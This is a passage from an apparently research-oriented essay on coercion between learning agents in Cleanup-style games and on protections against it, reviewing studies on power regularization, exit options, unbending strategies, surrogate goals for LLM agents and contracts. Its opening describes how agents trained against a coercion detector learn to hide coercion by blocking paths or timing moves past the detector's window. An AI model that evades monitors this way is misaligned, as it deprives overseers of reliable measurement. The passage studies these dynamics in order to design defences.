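Training agents against a coercion detector gives them an incentive to hide coercion, even in Cleanup, where they have no reputation to protect and can't pay to hide a move. If the detector lowers an agent's reward for zapping a worker that has left the river, training may favour blocking the worker's path instead, or waiting until the detector's time window has passed. An observer who wants a reliable measurement should keep at least one test out of training.

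### Measuring how much coercion moves

An experiment could use these measurements to test channel substitution directly. No known study has done so. The experiment would train the same kinds of agents in four settings, with penalties on or off and harmful moves on or off, and repeat each from many random starts. In each setting, the observer would measure what the worker loses by complying, then force the worker to refuse to check whether a threat explains the loss. The partner in the setting with neither penalties nor harmful moves would serve as the harmless partner.

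Suppose that with everything allowed, a coercer extracts 5 units per episode from the worker, 4 through fines and 1 through moves. After a ban on penalties, it extracts 3.5, all through moves. Write $F$ for what fines extracted before the ban, and $M_0$ and $M_1$ for what moves extracted before and after it. The share of the lost coercion that has moved is

$$D = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{F} = \frac{3.5 - 1}{4} = 62.5\%,$$

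while the total falls from 5 to 3.5, or by 30 per cent. A designer who audited only the penalty channel would see coercion drop from 4 units to nothing. The worker would still be losing 70 per cent of what it lost before. If $D$ rose above 100 per cent, the ban would have left the worker worse off than no ban at all.

One way to split the original 5 units of loss between fines and moves is to force refusals with both channels open and divide the loss in proportion to the extra harm each channel delivers after a refusal. This works when either channel adds a little to the pressure, but not when a demand needs both. In the earlier example, the worker lost 7 to a demand that succeeded only with fines and zaps together, so no particular part of the 7 can be attributed to either. A designer deciding whether to ban penalties mostly needs the totals, which avoid this problem.

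The setting with penalties but no harmful moves helps to interpret the results from the other settings. If penalties alone extract 4.5 units, harmful moves alone extract 3.5, and both together extract 5, then either can largely replace the other, and banning one will achieve little. If neither extracts anything alone but the two together extract 7, banning either one ends the coercion.

A rise in zapping after the ban could still reflect stronger competition for apples. As a control, the researchers could repeat the experiment but give the rival its own supply of apples that doesn't depend on the river, so that it gains nothing from the worker's cleaning. Any increase in zapping that also appears there is not a substitute for fines. They should also run a version in which only the rival loses the ability to fine, because a general ban also stops the worker from issuing fines, which would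 make the two effects hard to separate.

Banning penalties from the start of training tests whether agents learn to coerce through moves without penalties to build on. Banning them halfway through tests whether an agent that already coerces its partner finds another way to do so, which may be easier because the partner has already learned to give in. The hardest setting to build is one without harmful moves. Researchers can switch off a beam and let agents walk through one another, but an agent that eats apples still leaves fewer for the others. They would have to give each agent its own apples, which would change the game somewhat.

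## Which protections reach environment actions, and what do they cost?

A threat works when $(p-q)L$, the expected harm that depends on refusal, exceeds the compliance cost $c$. Weakening the harmful moves or giving the target a safe place to earn lowers the harm capacity $L$. A target can also refuse to give in, which removes the coercer's reason for making threats without changing $L$. Or the agents can sign agreements that attach payments to their environment actions. Unlike a ban on penalties, all of these protections can reach environment actions, but several also weaken agents that use the same moves against free-riders.

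### Weakening the harmful moves

In the worker's example, two 25-step zaps were enough to enforce a demand that meant a loss of 4 for the worker. Cutting each freeze to 20 steps lowers $L$ from 5 to 4, so even a perfectly consistent threat gives the worker no reason to comply. The limit should apply to the total time an agent can be frozen in an episode, because a coercer that can fire often can make up for short freezes.

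Limiting one action may achieve nothing if the coercer can do as much harm with another. If the coercer could also take 5 from the worker by stripping its apples, $L$ would stay at 5 however short the freezes were.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, leave the rules alone and train agents to avoid depending on one another too much. They define the power of agent $j$ over agent $i$ in state $s$ as

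$$\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid s] - \min_{a_j}\,\mathbb{E}[G_i \mid s, a_j],$$

where $G_i$ is $i$'s return from that state onwards. In the first term everyone follows its usual policy. In the second, $j$ takes the single action $a_j$ that hurts $i$ most, then goes back to its usual policy. Each agent maximises its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others hold over it. In one small game, a risky move earns 3, or 0 if the opponent attacks, while a safe move earns 2 whatever happens. The risky move scores $3 - 3\lambda$, so an agent prefers the safe one once $\lambda$ exceeds a third.

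The main test is a kitchen with two cooks, one supplying onions and the other tomatoes. Each has a private pot, and they share a closer one in the middle. They make the most soup, nine bowls, when one cook uses the shared pot, and eight bowls when both use their private pots. But the other cook can ruin the soup in the shared pot by adding the wrong ingredient. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion that takes away 100,000 points. The table compares ordinary training with the more reliable of two methods that Li and Dennis tested.

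| Kitchen | Training | Task reward | Power over each cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 and 204 |
| Ordinary | Power penalty | 94.4 | 86 and 77 |
| With explosions | Task reward only | 104.7 | about 140,000 and 242,000 |
| With explosions | Power penalty | 94.2 | 138 and 132 |

The agents gave up about a tenth of their reward in both versions. That loss seems worth accepting where an explosion is possible, but this is more doubtful where the worst outcome is a spoiled soup, especially since the agents lose the tenth even if no one ever threatens them.

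The other method replaces a co-player's action with a hostile one at random during training. It needs no separate power calculation, but with explosions the hostile action occurred only once in 10,000 steps, and average power stayed very high.

The measure has gaps as a protection against coercion. It detects a shot that freezes its target for 25 steps, because one action does all the damage, but it would largely miss an agent that blocks a corridor for 40 steps, because each step of standing there does almost no harm. It also compares $j$'s actions with $j$'s own usual conduct, so a co-player that already zaps at every opportunity may appear to have little power. Li and Dennis tested only games in which the cooks shared one reward and so had nothing to extort from each other. Their power-penalty method also needs a simulator that can restart from any state.

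### An exit or a secure income

Suppose a designer gives the worker a private apple patch, out of range of any beam, where it can earn 7 per episode. The worker's minimax value rises from 5 to 7, $L$ falls to 3, and the demand that would reduce its income by 4 fails. The patch only has to provide more than the 6 that the worker would keep after giving in, not its full normal income of 10. In general, a demand that would reduce the worker's income by $c$ fails if its secure income is greater than $V - c$.

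An escape route out of the coercer's reach also protects an agent if it leads somewhere the agent can earn reward. But in CleanUp-lite, the farthest place from a shooter standing among the apples is the river, which is where a coercer would try to drive its partner anyway.

Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, tested what happens when only the stronger side can end a relationship. One student played 60 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against two others at once. In some groups, this central player could replace one of the two every ten rounds with a third student who was sitting out. Anyone sitting out earned nothing. Nobody could fine anyone, so the central player's only added power in these groups was to stop playing with someone.

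Hilbe and colleagues counted a central player as an extortioner if it cooperated clearly less than its partners but still made cooperation profitable for them. When central players could not replace partners, 1 of 17 met both conditions, compared with 13 of 29 when they could. About three-quarters made cooperation profitable in either case, but the share that cooperated clearly less than their partners rose from 3 of 17 to 15 of 29. Partners of extortioners averaged 16.1 cents per interaction, against 22.1 for partners of other central players who could replace them. A partner that cooperated half the time or less faced a 51 per cent chance of replacement, compared with 17 per cent for the rest.

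Paying whoever was sitting out would have weakened this threat, and paying them close to 16 cents a round might have removed most of it, but the experiment didn't test this.

Experiments have also given learning agents partner choice, but not in a form that protects a target. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) let agents pick partners by reputation, and nearly all the partners they picked were cooperators. But a chosen agent could not refuse to play, so a cooperator could not avoid a partner that exploited it. No known experiment gives a threatened learning agent a way to leave and then measures whether the threats stop.

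A coercer may also be able to block the exit or strip the private patch before making its demand. The protection covers free-riders too, because an agent with a guaranteed 7 can lose at most 3 to any sanction, however little it contributes. It can leave to avoid a fair rule as easily as to avoid extortion.

### Refusing to reward threats

Extortion in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the target adapting while the extorter stays fixed. In *Outlearning extortioners*, Chen and Fu (2023) reverse these roles. They look for fixed strategies, which they call unbending, that make an adapting extorter earn less the more it demands.

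The algebra of Press and Dyson gives an example. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, let the target always cooperate after mutual cooperation. Let it cooperate with probability 0.3 after it alone cooperated, 0.8 after only the extorter did, and 0.2 after mutual defection. This enforces

$$s_Y - 3 = 2\,(s_X - 3),$$

so the target always falls twice as far below 3 as the extorter does. The extorter enforces its own relation, $s_X - 1 = \chi(s_Y - 1)$, where $\chi$ is the extortion factor. Two equations in two unknowns fix both scores.

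| Extortion factor | Extorter, against full cooperation | Target that fully cooperates | Extorter, against the unbending target | Unbending target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a fair split) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 2.11 | 1.22 |

The extorter gains by raising its factor if the target gives in, but it loses by doing so against the unbending target, where its best choice is a fair split.

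This lowers the target's own reward for as long as the extorter doesn't give in. At a factor of 3, the target gets 1.40 per round instead of 1.91, though the extorter loses three times as much. People seem willing to give up reward to resist extortion. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), participants matched with extortioners refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own gains and lowered the extortioners' gains more.

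An adapting co-player can also get stuck. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) studies a co-player that improves its strategy in small steps against a fixed, unbending one. Suppose cooperating takes 1 point from a player and gives the other 3, and the co-player never cooperates after a defection. Against one of the paper's unbending strategies, the co-player does best by always returning cooperation, which earns it 2 points per round. But if it starts by returning cooperation less than a fifth of the time, returning it slightly more often lowers its score, so it would drift towards always defecting, which earns it about 1.29. A learner that explores more widely could escape.

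*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that in larger groups, the number of unbending players stays almost constant as extorters raise their demands, and these players limit the damage to cooperation.

These results all come from games with two moves. In the worker's example, refusing to clean while being zapped leaves the worker with 5 instead of the 6 it would get by cleaning. An undisturbed episode is worth 4 more than an episode of cleaning, so one such episode makes up for the loss from four episodes of refusing. But if the coercer profits from the frozen worker's apples, it has no reason to stop, and refusing only spares the worker the cleaning. A worker that simply ignores zaps will also ignore them when the group fairly asks it to take its turn.

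Giving a language-model agent a surrogate goal, such as keeping threateners from burning their own money, leaves threats about as likely to succeed but makes refusal harmless. The best overall method in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* uses separate prompts. The model first decides whether a message threatens to burn money. If it does, the model is prompted to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, such as spreading rumours about a restaurant. A final prompt, which doesn't mention surrogate goals, has the model decide whether to give in. The steps are separate because a model that knows only money will be burned may refuse more often, and the threatener would then do better with the real threat.

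Across 101 written scenarios, the three-step method and fine-tuning matched the model's usual responses about equally well, and both did far better than a single prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects.

The agent's owner still loses whatever the agent concedes, and threateners have to believe in the surrogate goal before they will direct threats at it. The method also needs a threat made in words, so it has nothing to translate when a coercer in Cleanup fires without sending a message.

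### Agreements about conduct

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign contracts before they play. One agent proposes a rule that moves reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, and any agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, agents can still act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, the contract might transfer 1.5 in reward from a defector to a cooperator. A lone defector then gets −1.5 instead of 0, and its partner gets −1.5 instead of −3. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does, so both have a reason to sign. A blanket ban on penalties would forbid this contract because the contract takes reward from the defector. But unlike an ordinary fine, the transfer applies only to agents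 that accepted it in advance.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents fully observe the game and can write detailed enough contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward. Under such a contract, an agent could in principle lose reward for any environment action, including zapping another agent or blocking a doorway.

The contracts in their experiments covered much less. In Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four others nearby transferred up to 10 units of reward, shared among the other agents. In Cleanup, the other agents together gave an agent up to 0.2 units for each piece of waste it removed. Agents first practised under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which to propose and accept. In groups of two, four and eight, agents with contracts earned more total reward than separate learners or agents that could send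 gifts, except in two-agent Harvest, where apples were so plentiful that there was hardly a dilemma.

Payments under these contracts depend on apples eaten in sparse areas and waste cleaned. This deals well with an agent that stops cleaning, because it stops getting paid. But an agent could freeze a co-player or stand in its way without triggering any payment, and the researchers had removed the punishment beam from Harvest anyway. Adding a charge for zaps would be easy, since the game records who fired and who was hit. In the worker's example, a payment of 2.5 for each 25-step freeze would be full compensation. Enforcing a contract against blocking would require establishing that the other agent wanted to pass, which is the problem an observer faces in detecting coercion.

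Contracts have a deeper weakness if an agent can make threats before anyone signs. The proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and in equilibrium the others get only what they would have had without it. Suppose the coercer is the proposer, and zapping is worthwhile for it because it eats two of the frozen worker's apples. Without a contract, the worker gets 5 and the coercer gets 1.4. If the worker cleans, their total is 14, so the coercer can offer a contract that leaves the worker 5 and keep 9. Without the beam, it would have to leave the worker 10 and keep only 4. The total is 14 in both cases, so the theorem holds, but the threat halves the worker's share.

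If the worker proposed the contract instead, it would have to leave the coercer only 1.4 and could keep 12.6. Christoffersen and colleagues recognise that the proposer takes the whole gain, and suggest limiting the transfers a contract can make, though this may reduce total reward. Letting several agents propose contracts does not easily solve the problem, because an agent may then use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting another agent's.

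### The same moves deter free-riders

A group may need harmful actions to keep its members working. The 2021 experiments of Vinitsky and colleagues show how learning agents can come to use a zapping beam for this purpose. Each agent sees a public record of who zapped whom and what the target looked like beforehand, and trains a classifier on it to predict which behaviour the group will punish. The agent gets a bonus for zapping agents whose behaviour its classifier marks as disapproved, and a penalty twice as large for zapping anyone else.

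They tested these agents in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, berries grow faster the more one colour dominates. In a version of Cleanup with two kinds of pollution, apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, so others can spot a free-rider without having watched it.

Total reward rose in both games compared with agents that lacked the classifier's incentives. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in Cleanup, so the improvement came from a change in whom the agents zapped. In the berry game, they became more likely to zap free-riders than agents planting the dominant colour. A designer who removed the zapping beam, or trained agents not to base harm on others' conduct, would lose this benefit.

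The classifier learns what the group punishes, whether or not the rule is good. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because chance patterns of early punishment favoured them. The method would not prevent a majority from learning to punish a minority for leaving the river while the majority ate. The learned rules were also fragile. When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier learn throughout training instead of freezing it, total reward rose early and then fell. They suggest that the agents may have forgotten how to punish conduct that had become rare.

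Dasgupta and Musolesi compare punishment by an agent's own partner with punishment by agents outside the pair. Five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs and could punish after each round. Punishing reduced the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, but agents that punished a defector received a bonus from the environment. When the bonus was 7, punishing a defector left the punisher 3 worse off overall, so agents didn't learn to punish and cooperation failed. Cooperation emerged under every arrangement when the bonus was 12, which left the punisher 2 better off.

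Partners at first punished cooperators as well as defectors. They began to tell them apart after about 140 episodes, and cooperation began to rise quickly at around episode 350 of 2,000. Outsiders were better at telling cooperators from defectors early on and produced cooperation sooner and at a higher level, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Groups in which only partners punished therefore ended with more total reward. Combining both kinds of punishment produced the most cooperation and the least reward, because agents had twice as many chances to punish wrongly.

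The bonus is a possible protection, since it makes the payoff from a harmful move depend on what the target did. An agent that hurts a cooperator loses 10 to take away 3, so threatening one would hardly be worthwhile for a coercer. But as described, the bonus doesn't depend on the punisher's own conduct. An agent that always defects could punish its partner for defecting in return and come out 2 ahead, much like the lone eater that fines a cleaner for leaving the river. A designer could withhold the bonus from punishers that had defected themselves, provided their defection can be detected. This is possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Cleanup someone would have to decide how much cleaning is enough.

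### Restricting the channel or the harm

The case for restricting only the penalty channel is mostly practical. The designer writes one rule and checks it against a log, without modelling the environment. The rule can also remove the largest threats, such as the fining beam's 50-point fine, while leaving agents their ordinary moves to use against free-riders. The objection is that a demand can still succeed if the target would lose less by complying than from the harm other agents can still inflict, and the same rule may have removed the target's means of retaliating.

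A limit on total harm capacity covers every action, including those the designer never recognised as harmful. To check it, the designer has to find the coercer's worst policy against the target's best defence, for every agent and every group that might act together. In a large environment, this means training attackers and defenders with no guarantee that either is good. A weak attacker will do less harm than a better one could, so the environment will look safer than it is. On a live online service, the designer may not be able to run the test at all.

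Such a limit can still leave a group able to enforce fair demands, because the target usually loses less by meeting a fair demand than an extortionate one. Suppose an agent that does all the cleaning loses 4 per episode. If five agents share the work equally, each loses about 0.8. With $L$ capped at 2, the group can still enforce equal shares at any contingency above 0.4, but nobody can make one agent do everything. The cap has to apply to the co-players' combined actions, since four agents that could each take 2 from the target could together take 8.

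Under this cap, a coercer could still extract up to 2, half of all the cleaning. With two agents, a fair share is already 2, so the cap would have to be higher for either agent to enforce it. A cap of 3 would let a coercer demand up to three-quarters of the work. It is harder to permit sanctions against free-riding without also permitting extortion when fewer agents share a task.
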